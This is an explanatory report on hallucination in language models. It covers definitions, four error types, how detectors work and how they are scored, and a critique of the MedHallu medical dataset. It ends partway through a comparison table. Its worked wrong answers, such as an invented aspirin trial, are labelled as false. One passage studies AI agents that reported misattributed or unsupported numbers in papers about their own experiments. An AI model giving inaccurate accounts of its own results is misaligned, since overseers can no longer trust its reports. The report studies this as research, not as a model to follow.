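# Fabrication and other types of hallucination in language models, and why detectors trained on one type often miss another

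## Hallucinations, detectors and how detection is scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the text reads fluently whether or not it is correct. Researchers call an output a hallucination when it seems sound but is false, unsupported, irrelevant to the question or misleadingly incomplete, though they disagree about how many of these faults should count. The problem has persisted through several generations of models. In *HalluWorld*'s tests (2026), the best systems rarely misreported what they had directly observed, but they still made mistakes about earlier events and about what an action would lead to.

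A detector is any procedure that scores how likely an output is to be a hallucination. Many detectors learn from examples of errors, and those examples may be mostly of one kind. A detector trained on them may not catch the other kinds.

### What counts as a hallucination

An output can fail to match the facts of the world, a text that the user supplied, or the question itself. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) found all three standards in use and no agreed definition of hallucination. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the word first meant machine translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for any passage that the source document did not support, true or not. As models began to answer questions from memory, the word came to include factual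 errors in general.

The same sentence can count as a hallucination under one standard and as correct under another. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might mark it correct. Liu and colleagues propose specifying, for every test, a "reference world" (whatever the test takes as the truth) and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in that world.

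That definition leaves out the third standard. Liu and colleagues class a failure to follow instructions as a separate kind of error, because a model can get all its facts right and still ignore what the user wanted. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, count it as hallucination. In one of their examples, a user asks for an Arabic translation, and the model instead remarks that plastic is common in the ocean.

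An older pair of terms describes errors against a supplied text. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the text, while an extrinsic one adds something that the text cannot support, though it may be true. Some researchers judge extrinsic errors against the model's training data instead.

Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% required the error to be confident or plausible. They would exclude an answer that begins "I am not sure but maybe", since it warns the reader. The word "confabulation" has two nearly opposite meanings, depending on who uses it. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a wrong answer that is arbitrary, so the model may well answer correctly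 if asked again. Kim and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that rephrasing or repeating the question does not correct.

### Four wrong answers to one question

The correct answer to the question "How does aspirin reduce inflammation?" is that aspirin blocks cyclooxygenase and so lowers the production of prostaglandins. Elshaer and Lizaola-Mayo (2024) explain in *Evaluating the Role of Aspirin in Liver Disease* that aspirin irreversibly inhibits two forms of the enzyme, COX-1 and COX-2, and that blocking COX-2 stops the body making the prostaglandins that promote inflammation. Here are four ways to get the answer wrong.

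| Type | Meaning | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Stating as real something made up, such as a study, a statistic, an entity or a source | "In a 2021 trial of 4,300 patients, aspirin cut inflammation by 91%." (No such trial exists.) |
| Misinterpretation | Answering a different question from the one asked, possibly with true statements | "Aspirin comes in several strengths, and the right dose depends on the condition." |
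| Incomplete information | Staying on the question but omitting what is needed to answer it | "It reduces swelling." |
| Misattribution | Linking real things wrongly, such as a drug to the wrong mechanism or a claim to the wrong source | "It blocks calcium channels in immune cells, which stops them releasing histamine." |

The calcium-channel answer is a shortened version of one in *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a medical dataset that treats all four types as hallucinations. Only two of the four answers would qualify under Liu and colleagues' definition, because the replies about dosage and swelling contain nothing false. The two false answers are wrong in different ways. The calcium-channel answer gives a false link between aspirin, calcium channels and histamine, which all exist, while the other answer refers to a trial that does not exist. If the user had pasted in a leaflet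 that explained cyclooxygenase and mentioned no trials, the calcium-channel answer would be an intrinsic hallucination and the invented trial an extrinsic one.

### How detectors work

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes these activations as input. A linear probe computes the probability of an error as p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

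The weights have to come from labelled examples. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had a frontier model with web search check the names, dates and citations in long answers, then trained probes on the resulting labels. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50, so some of the training labels were probably wrong.

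Uncertainty scores need no such examples. The simplest take the probabilities that the model gave its own tokens and treat low ones as a warning. Sampling methods put the same question to the model several times and measure how far the answers disagree. The semantic entropy of Farquhar and colleagues measures the disagreement in meaning, not wording. They draw ten answers, group those that imply one another, and compute −Σ p ln p, where p is, in the simpler version, the share of answers in each group. Ten answers that all name cyclooxygenase give 0, however the model words them. If five name cyclooxygenase, three calcium channels and two histamine receptors, the entropy is about 1.03. (Ten identical wrong answers also give 0.)

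An entailment classifier takes two texts and predicts whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or is neutral to it. Used as a detector, it compares an answer with a source text or with evidence from a search. Ready-made classifiers trained on ordinary sentence pairs are available, so the user doesn't need to collect examples of hallucinations. According to *HalluScan* (2026), the results depend on how well the system splits the answer into claims and finds evidence for each.

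A language model can also be prompted to judge whether an answer is sound, given the question, the answer and perhaps a source. It can catch subtler faults than simpler methods do, but it can also hallucinate, and every verdict requires another run of a large model.

Detectors in the last family, such as FActScore and SAFE, split an answer into separate claims, search for evidence on each and check the claim against what they find. Obeso and colleagues consider this too slow for live use, since one sentence can yield tens of claims and each claim can require several searches. Alansari and Luqman add that outdated or incomplete documents can lead these detectors to pass false claims or flag true ones. The families overlap, since lookup systems need an entailment classifier or a judge to compare claims with the evidence, and semantic entropy needs one to group the answers.

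*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of detectors and benchmarks, describes how much training each of these methods needs. Probes need a fairly small set of labelled examples, and classifiers fine-tuned on hallucinated text need many more. Uncertainty scores typically need only a threshold above which the detector raises a flag. Sampling methods and prompted judges may need no training, although some teams show the judge a few examples first, as with FaithJudge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). Belikova and Rykov observe that more supervision often raises accuracy on familiar data but makes the detector transfer less well to other data.

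### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector scores ten answers, of which four are hallucinations and six are sound.

| Answers | Scores |
|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Sound answers | 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |

At a threshold of 0.55, the detector flags four answers, three of which are hallucinations. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations, here 3/4. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, also 3/4. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.75. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector flags all four hallucinations but also three sound answers, so recall rises to 1, precision falls to 4/7, and F1 falls to 0.73.

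AUROC needs no threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random hallucination above a random sound answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score sound answers above hallucinations. The ten answers make 24 pairs of one hallucination and one sound answer, and the hallucination scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. For comparison, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across the 30 combinations of task and model that Farquhar and colleagues studied.

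The two kinds of measure can disagree on new data. If every score in the example fell by a third, their order and the AUROC would stay the same. But at the old threshold of 0.55, the detector would catch only one hallucination out of four, and F1 would drop to 0.4. The detector would still separate good answers from bad and would need only a new threshold. If the AUROC itself falls towards 0.5, the detector is losing that ability to separate them, and changing the threshold won't restore it.

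F1 can also mislead, because a detector can earn a passable score by flagging nearly everything. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 for each detector that produced a graded score. With its threshold set this way, one version of SelfCheckGPT, a sampling method, had a recall of 0.94, a precision of 0.21 and an F1 of 0.34 on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on retrieved documents. The paper's figures imply that about 18% of the test answers were hallucinations, so flagging every answer would have given an F1 of about 0.30.

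A single score can also hide which type of error a detector misses. Suppose that the hallucinations at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 are invented trials and the one at 0.3 is an incomplete answer, "It reduces swelling." The overall AUROC is 0.83, but against the six sound answers, the invented trials alone give 0.94 and the incomplete answer alone gives 0.5, which is no better than chance.

### Transfer and the three changes

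Transfer is how well a detector performs on data that differ from its training data. For example, a probe might be trained on invented drug trials that a model produced in ordinary use. Testing it on the calcium-channel answer changes the type of error. Testing it on invented court cases changes the domain, meaning the subject matter or the task. Testing it on invented drug trials that researchers told a model to write changes the origin, meaning how the wrong text came about, while the type of error and the subject stay the same.

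Origin is the easiest of the three to overlook. Belikova and Rykov distinguish natural errors, synthetic errors that researchers write or prompt for, and an intermediate kind that a model makes when someone sets it up to fail, for instance by withholding a document it needs. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned and tested a detector on one dataset at a time. It scored an F1 of 0.996 on held-out answers from HaluEval, where a model had written wrong answers on request, but only 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, both of which contain natural errors. These scores don't measure transfer between datasets, and the datasets differ in their questions as well as in origin. Still, the gap suggests that a classifier can learn the marks of text written to be wrong without learning much about hallucination.

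Most published transfer tests train a detector on one dataset and test it on another, which can change the type of hallucination, its domain and its origin together. If the AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.60, any of these changes could be responsible. Alansari and Luqman warn that detectors trained on specific tasks or synthetic errors may fail on unseen types of hallucination and on unfamiliar tasks, but their warning leaves unclear which change would cause the failure. A cleaner test of whether learning to spot one type of error helps a detector with another would keep the questions and the way of producing errors fixed and change only the type, say from invented trials to false mechanisms.

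## The four categories and the medical dataset that defines them

A test that changes only the type of error needs wrong answers sorted by type. MedHallu, the medical dataset from which the four types come, provides them. Pandit and colleagues had a language model write a wrong answer to each of 10,000 medical questions with known answers, and labelled each wrong answer with one of the four types. They then measured how often another model caught each type, and concluded that fabrications were the easiest to catch and incomplete answers the hardest. Their evidence is much stronger for the claim about incomplete answers than for the one about fabrications.

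### From six categories to four

MedHallu adapted its categories from an earlier scheme for general questions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KnowHalu*, sorted wrong answers into six types.

| Type in KnowHalu | Example | What MedHallu did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague or broad answer | Primary language in Barcelona? "European languages." | Dropped |
| Parroting | Title of John Steinbeck's novel about the Dust Bowl? "Steinbeck wrote about the Dust Bowl." | Dropped |
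| Overgeneralisation | Types of movies Christopher Nolan has worked on? "Biographical film." | Dropped |
| Misinterpretation of question | Capital of France? "France is in Europe." | Kept |
| Negation or incomplete information | Author of *Pride and Prejudice*? "Not written by Charles Dickens." | Redefined |
| Fabrication | Release year of "The Sound of Silence"? "1966." (It was 1964.) | Narrowed |

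Zhang and colleagues call every type except fabrication a "non-fabrication hallucination". Such answers are typically true but don't give what the question asked for. They argue that most detectors look for false facts and so miss these answers. Their own system therefore first has a language model try to extract from the answer the specific detail that the question requested. "European languages" names no particular language, so the model should return "NONE", and the system then labels the answer a hallucination without checking any facts. It checks the remaining answers against retrieved evidence. Zhang and colleagues had considered simply asking a model to spot evasive answers, but this often flagged correct ones.

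In KnowHalu, fabrication means any false detail, including a wrong release year. Pandit and colleagues use the word only for invented research, and they add a new category for false biological mechanisms. They also redefine incomplete information as leaving out essential details. In KnowHalu, it meant denying something without giving the right answer.

| Type in MedHallu | Definition | Published example |
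|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of question | Misunderstanding the question and so giving an irrelevant response | Does high-dose vitamin C improve survival in sepsis? Vitamin C is water-soluble and plays a role in immune function. |
| Incomplete information | Staying on topic but omitting details essential to a full answer | How does penicillin treat strep throat? "Penicillin kills bacteria." |
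| Mechanism and pathway misattribution | Giving a false biological mechanism, molecular pathway or disease process that contradicts established medical knowledge | Aspirin reduces inflammation by blocking calcium channels in immune cells. |
| Methodological and evidence fabrication | Inventing research methods, statistics or clinical outcomes | How successful is ACL (knee ligament) reconstruction? A "quantum-guided" technique with gold-infused grafts succeeded in 99.7% of 10,543 patients. |

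Pandit and colleagues consulted medical research papers when they chose these categories, but they also had a practical reason for dropping three of the old ones. It is hard to get a generator to write a vague or parroting answer that could mislead another model. The four types are therefore partly a list of errors that a model can write convincingly on request, and they don't cover every error. For example, a wrong date or a reversed study conclusion doesn't clearly fit any of them.

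Not all four would count as hallucinations under Liu and colleagues' definition or under the auditing rule in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026). The auditing rule excludes vague and incomplete answers unless they contradict the reference answer or contain a specific false detail, so "Penicillin kills bacteria" would be an incorrect answer but not a hallucination.

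### How a wrong answer gets into MedHallu

1. **Questions.** The questions and correct answers come from PubMedQA, a collection based on the abstracts of biomedical papers. Pandit and colleagues took 1,000 questions that experts had annotated and 9,000 at random from a machine-labelled part.

2. **Writing.** Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, receives the question, the correct answer, a relevant passage, and descriptions of the four types. It picks a type itself and writes a wrong answer about as long as the correct one. Asked for the main cause of type 1 diabetes, for example, it might replace the body's immune attack on its insulin-producing cells with "a viral infection that specifically targets the pancreas". Pandit and colleagues found that letting the model choose the type worked better than assigning one.

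3. **Fooling other models.** GPT-4o mini, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B each see the wrong answer beside the correct one, without the passage, and pick the one that looks more accurate. A wrong answer that fools one model counts as easy, two as medium and all three as hard. An answer that fools none of them fails.

4. **Entailment check.** An entailment classifier tests whether the wrong answer H merely rewords the correct answer G. The score is E = min(NLI(H→G), NLI(G→H)), where NLI(x→y) is the classifier's confidence that y follows from x. The answer passes if E is below 0.75, so it needs to fail in only one direction. "Penicillin kills bacteria" can pass because it follows from a full explanation, while the full explanation doesn't follow from it.

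5. **Revision.** When an answer fails either check, GPT-4o mini explains what makes it easy to spot, using a text-improvement method called TextGrad, and the generator tries again. Each question gets up to five attempts.

6. **Fallback.** If every attempt fails, the pipeline keeps the one most similar to the correct answer and labels it easy.

The type label is thus the generator's own description of its answer. Pandit and colleagues report no human check of these labels, and two of the three labelled samples they print fit their categories badly. One question asks whether visual loss from amblyopia (lazy eye) is permanent. The correct answer describes older people whose weak eye recovered after the good eye failed. The wrong answer, labelled "incomplete information", contradicts this finding by stating that the loss is permanent unless treated in childhood. Another question asks whether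 routine laboratory markers can distinguish alcoholic from non-alcoholic liver inflammation. They can't, but the wrong answer, labelled "misinterpretation", states that they help to distinguish "various types" of the non-alcoholic disease. This shifts the comparison slightly, but the answer's main fault is a false claim about the markers.

All three of these samples answer yes-or-no questions. The simplest way to get such a question wrong is to reverse the answer, but the generator had no category for reversed answers. It may have labeled many of them as misinterpretation, which would help explain why that category makes up 76% of the dataset.

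The generator and judge prompts that Pandit and colleagues print both still describe incomplete information in KnowHalu's old sense, as pointing out what is untrue without supplying the right answer. The generator's prompt also requires a justification, with supporting citations, for every wrong answer. In the diabetes example, the justification invents a 2018 study and a sympathetic expert. The prompt therefore requires the generator to fabricate evidence for every question, but this evidence never reaches the detector because the judge's prompt includes only the answer.

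### The category shares and detection rates

The paper gives two sets of detection rates, one in its text and one in a chart, and they disagree.

| Type | Wrong answers | Share | Rated hard | Detected (text) | Detected (chart) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | 7,600 | 76.0% | 35% | 68.8% | 64% |
| Incomplete information | 1,222 | 12.2% | 41% | 54% | 54% |
| Misattribution | 1,129 | 11.3% | 34% | 68% | 70% |
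| Fabrication | 49 | 0.5% | 37% | 76.6% | 69% |

The shares come from one generator under one prompt, so they don't show how often models make each error in ordinary use. *CuraView* (2026) found a very different mix in a small study of natural errors. It ran its detector on 25 hospital discharge summaries that Meditron-7B, a medical model, had written from patient records. The detector flagged 45 of the 154 sentences and classed 38 of those (84%) as invented facts. No physician confirmed these results, and an invented fact about a patient differs from an invented trial. Still, 0.5% is probably a poor estimate of how much fabrication a medical detector will encounter.

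The detection rates all come from one fairly small judge, Qwen2-7B according to the chart's caption. Fabrication has the highest detection rate in the text, by almost eight points, but in the chart misattribution's rate is slightly higher. The chart's 69% matches 34 catches out of 49, but the text's 76.6% matches no whole number of catches, since 37 would be 75.5% and 38 would be 77.6%.

It's also unclear whether the rates measure recall. For Qwen2.5-7B, the only 7B Qwen model in the main results, the published F1 and precision imply a recall of about 44% without the source passage and 81% with it. Weighted by the size of each type, the rates in the text average 67% and those in the chart 63%, so neither set matches either recall figure. The rates may instead be accuracies over wrong and correct answers together. If the test had equal numbers of both, Qwen2.5-7B's overall accuracy without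 the passage would be about 64%, close to the chart's average. A judge that accepted every answer would then score 50%, only slightly below the 54% for incomplete answers.

### Whether fabrication is the easiest type to catch

Even if 76.6% is the right figure, 49 answers are too few to support the ranking. The standard error of a rate p measured on n answers is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.766 × 0.234/49), or about 6 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is twice that, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 88%. The rates for misinterpretation and misattribution are both within that range.

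The filter makes the ranking even harder to interpret. It rejects or revises wrong answers that all three filter models detect, so the dataset mostly contains the more convincing examples of each type. Without the passage, GPT-4o mini, one of the filter models, had an F1 of 0.78 on easy answers and 0.45 on hard ones, but the hard answers are by definition ones it had already missed. GPT-4o, which took no part in the filtering, fell less, from 0.84 to 0.63. The judge that produced the rates by type was either another of the filter models or a model closely related to one, so its rates partly repeat the filter's results.

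By the filter's measure, fabrications were not especially easy to detect. They fooled all three models 37% of the time, slightly more often than misinterpretations or misattributions did, but with 49 answers this difference also means little.

The published example probably makes fabrication look easier to detect than it is. A reader needs no medical knowledge to doubt a quantum-guided operation with gold-infused grafts and no complications in 10,543 patients. The prompt instructed the generator to avoid outlandish claims because subtle errors are harder to detect, so most of the 49 fabrications are presumably less absurd. An invented trial with an ordinary number of patients and a believable result would be a better test.

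The result for incomplete answers is much firmer. With 1,222 answers, the margin of error is about 3 points, and the detection rate is 10 to 15 points lower than for misinterpretation, depending on which set of figures is right. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to models struggling to judge partial information. The judge's instructions may also have contributed. Its task was to look for a factual contradiction, and the prompt described an incomplete answer as one that only points out what is untrue. "Penicillin kills bacteria" does neither, so a judge that followed the prompt closely had little reason to flag it.

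None of these rates measures transfer between types. The judge was a model prompted with descriptions of all four types, and it had not been trained on labelled examples of any of them. Its low rate on incomplete answers suggests that they were hard for this judge under this prompt. It doesn't show that a detector trained on fabrications would miss incomplete answers, or the reverse. MedHallu in its present form is also a poor source of training data for testing this, because a detector could learn from at most 49 fabrications.

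### What an average score hides

Overall recall is the average of the recall on each type, weighted by that type's share of the wrong answers: R = Σ sₜrₜ, where sₜ is the share of type t and rₜ is the recall on it. If recall on one type falls from rₜ to zero, overall recall falls by sₜrₜ.

If the rates in the text are recall, overall recall on MedHallu is 66.9%. If the detector stopped catching fabrications, recall would fall by 0.0049 × 0.766, or about 0.4 percentage points, to 66.6% after rounding. That drop is smaller than the sampling error on the overall figure, which is about 0.9 points either way, so nobody looking only at the total would notice it. A detector that missed every fabrication but caught every other wrong answer would still have a recall of 99.5%. Missing every misinterpretation would cut recall from 66.9% to about 15%.

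The overall AUROC hides the failure in the same way. As long as each type of hallucination is compared with the same set of non-hallucinated answers, the overall AUROC is also an average of the scores for each type, weighted by that type's share of the hallucinations. If the AUROC on fabrications fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the overall AUROC would drop by only 0.002.

The same detector would score very differently on another mix of errors. If 38 of every 45 errors were fabrications, as in *CuraView*'s count of invented facts, a detector that missed all of them could reach a recall of at most 16%. Belikova and Rykov make the general point that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together, not the detector alone. Giving the four types equal weight would expose the problem, because the average would fall from about 67% to 48% if the detector missed every fabrication. But 49 answers would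 then determine a quarter of the score.

The benchmark is now largely too easy for newer models, but their overall scores leave the same question open. In the original tests, GPT-4o, the best model, had an F1 of 0.74 without the source passage and 0.88 with it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedHallu*, a later run of 13 models on 2,000 items, marks the benchmark as saturated, which usually means that the leading models' scores are too high to separate them. The page gives no results by type, but it includes each model's response to each item, so anyone could calculate them using MedHallu's labels. However, if half of the items are wrong answers in MedHallu's usual proportions, only about five items are fabrications.

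## Telling fabrication from the other three types in hard cases

In MedHallu, the model that wrote each wrong answer also labeled its type, and some of the labels look wrong. Testing whether a detector trained on fabrications also catches misattributions requires labels that a second person could reproduce. Real errors are harder to sort than textbook examples because they often mix types. A citation may pair real authors with an invented paper, or a model may misread a question and then make up facts. Simple rules are enough to classify most of these cases, but the four-type scheme doesn't cover a made-up number that turns out to be right or an answer with two faults.

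### What each type gets wrong

| Type | Standard broken | Where the error sits | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Facts of the world | A name, number, title or event that doesn't exist | A search of a record so complete that a real item would be in it |
| Misattribution | Facts of the world, or a source | The link between two real things | The source itself, or an account of the true link |
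| Misinterpretation | The question | The whole answer | The question, read by someone who knows what it means |
| Incomplete information | The question | Something absent from the answer | A full answer, or the text that the answer should have drawn on |

Evidence that exposes one type of hallucination often doesn't expose another. Looking up calcium channels and histamine confirms that both exist, but doesn't show that the account of aspirin is false. Checking every sentence of the answer about aspirin doses would find no errors.

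Fabrication is unusual because the evidence for it is that something is missing from a record, so the strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the record. *GhostCite* (2026) checked 331,809 citations that language models had generated against a nearly complete record. It found that 50.29% failed verification, and a manual check of 400 failures confirmed 392 as fabricated. The other eight were mostly items that weren't papers or that databases had indexed badly. A gap in a folder of saved results would be much weaker evidence, because people and programs often don't save everything.

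Misinterpretation and omission can both occur in an answer that contains no false sentences. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists question a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, about their own papers. The team sorted the errors in 68 answers into 20 patterns, then had ten more scientists review answers about their own papers. Mixtral 8x7B is old and small by current standards, so the kinds of error it made are more informative than their frequency. One scientist asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics, and the model described their properties and uses. The scientist remarked that "none of it's wrong", but the model had not answered the question.

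In a case of omission, a scientist asked how engineers had characterised a microphone's performance before deployment. The model correctly said that they had measured sensitivity, frequency response, distortion and noise floor. It left out the calibration settings, the equipment and the test environment, and the experts thought the answer would mislead readers without them.

The ten scientists didn't notice all errors equally. They first commented freely, then went through the answers again with a checklist.

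| Error | Scientists who raised it unprompted | Scientists who raised it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the question | 8 | 1 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Answered a different question | 1 | 2 |
| Invented all or part of a citation | 1 | 8 |

The checklist figures for the first two errors are presumably low because so many scientists had already mentioned them. The figures count scientists, not errors, so they aren't detection rates. Still, they suggest that fabrication may not be the easiest type to catch. A scientist who knows a paper well can see at once that an answer misses the paper's point, but has to look up a citation to learn that it is false.

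An omission doesn't make any sentence in the output false, because what remains can still follow from the input. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) considers systems that must express all of their input. Suppose the input describes a cheap Italian restaurant. "It is an Italian restaurant" follows from the input, but the input doesn't follow from it, so the output, which omits the price, is too weak. "It is an affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant" is too strong because it adds "vegetarian", and "It is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" contradicts the input. These logical tests can't identify an irrelevant answer. "The cat is on the mat" falls in the same class as "It is a vegetarian restaurant", because the input neither implies nor rules out either sentence.

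An answer that misses the question is also incomplete in a sense, so we need a rule to separate misinterpretation from incompleteness. A workable one is to imagine a good full answer and ask whether the existing text would stay in it. "It reduces swelling" could stay, with "by blocking cyclooxygenase" added, so it is incomplete. An editor would cut the account of what diffractive optics are used for, so that answer is a misinterpretation. Some questions have more than one fair reading. For example, one question asked whether two sets of findings agreed, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues accepted an answer about how the findings fitted together.

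### Real papers and false findings

Suppose an answer cites a real paper for a finding that the paper doesn't contain. The rule is to check the paper and the finding separately. If another study reported the finding, the answer has only credited it to the wrong paper, so the error is a misattribution. If nobody has reported it, the finding is a fabrication, even though the paper exists.

*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) uses "fabricated" more broadly than this report does. It sorts fabricated citations into three levels: papers that don't exist, citations that mix real and false details, and real papers that don't support the claim. A detector trained on all three levels would learn to label some misattributions as fabrications.

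Real papers are often cited for claims they support only in part. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), an audit of answers to unsolved biomedical questions, a model judge rated 28.1% of the citations it could evaluate as partial support. In a stricter check of 25 such citations, ten no longer counted as support. A claim can also have support despite a wrong citation. Among answers that met the audit's standard for grounding but cited a wrong paper, 73% also cited one that did support them. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that the factual accuracy of cited claims from AI research agents ranged from 39% to 77% across models, but these figures don't separate misattributed facts from invented ones.

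Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, tried to separate fabrication from the other types in papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by comparing each with the agent's saved files. Of the 53 numbers that lacked support, 47 appeared in the files as something else. For example, one paper reported a standard deviation as an error, and another credited its own method with the baseline model's result. The other six had no supporting entry. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that most unsupported numbers are real values that were misattributed.

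The count is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears, because the files held so many numbers that an invented one would usually match something. The team changed the final digits of reported numbers to make values that were certainly wrong, and 87% of these still matched an entry somewhere, or 72% with bulk data left out. At those rates, if the agents had invented all 53 numbers, roughly 38 to 46 would have matched anyway.

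Some of the 47 look like copying errors, since the matching entry is the right kind of quantity from the wrong run. Others look more like coincidence, so the 47 may include some fabrications. For example, one paper gave 1.57 as the overhead multiplier for a quantum operation, and the matching entry was a running time of 1.57 seconds. A labeller should call a number misattributed only if they can point to a plausible original, not just an entry with the same digits.

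The six missing numbers don't prove fabrication either. Some came from earlier literature, and the agents may have calculated others while writing and never saved them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues decline to call any of them fabricated.

### Real authors and an invented title

A citation with real authors and an invented title is a fabrication if the cited work doesn't exist, however many of its other details are real. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, similarly counts a citation with an altered or invented title as hallucinated if authoritative databases contain no exact or canonical match. If the title belongs to a real paper but the author list names other real people, the error is a misattribution.

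*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) has cases on both sides of this line. The detection company GPTZero had found 100 hallucinated citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Ansari classed 66 of them as total fabrications and 27 as "partial attribute corruption", which mixes real and false details. One of the 27 is a fabrication, because the paper it describes doesn't exist. It lists nine power engineers who did publish together in 2020, but gives a false title, volume and page numbers. Another is a misattribution, because it gives the title of a real paper on machine reasoning but drops two of its authors, adds a researcher who didn't write it and names the wrong conference.

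Four more citations named an invented paper but gave a working identifier for an unrelated real one. Each contains two errors, but counts as a fabrication under the existence rule. A reader who clicks the link and sees a real paper may not notice that it isn't the one cited.

Ansari reports that all 100 citations combined several kinds of failure. This is partly due to the method, since Ansari gave each citation both a primary and a secondary category. A wholly invented citation also nearly always has a plausible invented title, which is one of the secondary categories. Ansari categorized all the citations alone.

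The NeurIPS sample is mostly fabrication and the sample of agents' numbers is mostly misattribution. The difference is weak evidence of how often models make each error, because each search method favoured the type that turned out to be most common. GPTZero's tool flags citations that it can't verify, so it would miss a real paper credited with the wrong finding. Alfaqeeh and colleagues searched crowded files in which almost any number had a match.

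### An invented statistic that is right

Suppose a model that has no information about a trial writes that 62% of patients improved, and the trial's report happens to give the same figure. The four-type scheme has no usable rule for this case. The figure is a fabrication if "fabrication" refers to how the model produced it, but the answer alone doesn't show whether the model made the figure up or had learned it.

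Liu and colleagues' definition excludes it because the claim is true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) can count a true claim as a hallucination, because it compares the output with the supplied text or the model's training data rather than with the world. Applying that test to this number would require searching the training data, which few outsiders can do. The safest course is to mark the number as unsupported and leave it out of any comparison between types. If the answer also names an invented trial as the source, the trial is still a fabrication.

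### An omission that reverses medical advice

Suppose a leaflet allows two tablets a day except for people on blood thinners, and a patient on blood thinners asks about the dose. The answer "The usual dose is two tablets a day" is true but dangerously incomplete, while "You can take two tablets a day" is false because "you" refers to a patient on blood thinners.

The rule is to judge what the answer literally states. If every statement is true, the error is an omission, however harmful. If the missing words make a statement false, the answer contains a false claim. The four types have no clear place for such a claim or for a reversed yes-or-no answer.

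Literal truth is a lenient standard. In one of van Deemter's examples, a weather forecast doesn't mention a hurricane, and listeners infer that there won't be one. Van Deemter argues that an evaluation should consider what a text implies as well as what it states. A labeller who did so would mark the first answer about the tablets as false too, so a dataset needs to specify which standard its labellers used.

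Harm needs a separate scale because errors of the same form can have different consequences. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, compares two errors in a summary of a medical consultation. Falsely recording that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong care, while falsely recording that the patient's wife was vomiting probably wouldn't.

### A misread question answered with invented facts

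One question in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues was about "BVI noise", where BVI stands for blade-vortex interaction. The model expanded the letters as "Boundary Value Problem" and described the wrong kind of sound source. The team classed this as hallucinated terminology, but the model had also misread the question.

Their schema allows several labels for one answer. MedHallu allows only one and gives no order of priority. KnowHalu checks whether an answer gives the requested detail before it checks any facts, so its method would give priority to misinterpretation. A labeller can check for misinterpretation by supposing that every invented fact is true. If the answer would still fail to answer the question, it contains a misinterpretation as well as a fabrication. It should carry both labels, and a test meant to change only the type of error should exclude it.

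### How the four types map onto other classifications

Two older pairs of terms divide hallucinations differently from the four types. The first pair is intrinsic and extrinsic. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses these terms in their original sense, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts a source text and an extrinsic one goes beyond it.

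Bang and colleagues use the same two terms but define them differently. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input, whether it contradicts the input or adds something the input doesn't support. They call it extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data and the input can't settle the matter. If a summary adds a true fact that the source doesn't mention, Ji and colleagues would call it extrinsic, while Bang and colleagues could call it intrinsic.

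The other pair is factuality and faithfulness, which Bang and colleagues trace to a survey by Huang and colleagues. A factuality error conflicts with real-world facts, and a faithfulness error departs from the user's text or instructions.

| Type | Intrinsic/extrinsic, original meaning | Intrinsic/extrinsic, revised meaning | Factuality/faithfulness | Where the mapping breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
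| Fabrication | Usually extrinsic | Extrinsic, or intrinsic if the answer had to keep to a supplied text | Factuality, and also faithfulness if there is a supplied text | In the revised meaning, an invention that matches the training data is not a hallucination |
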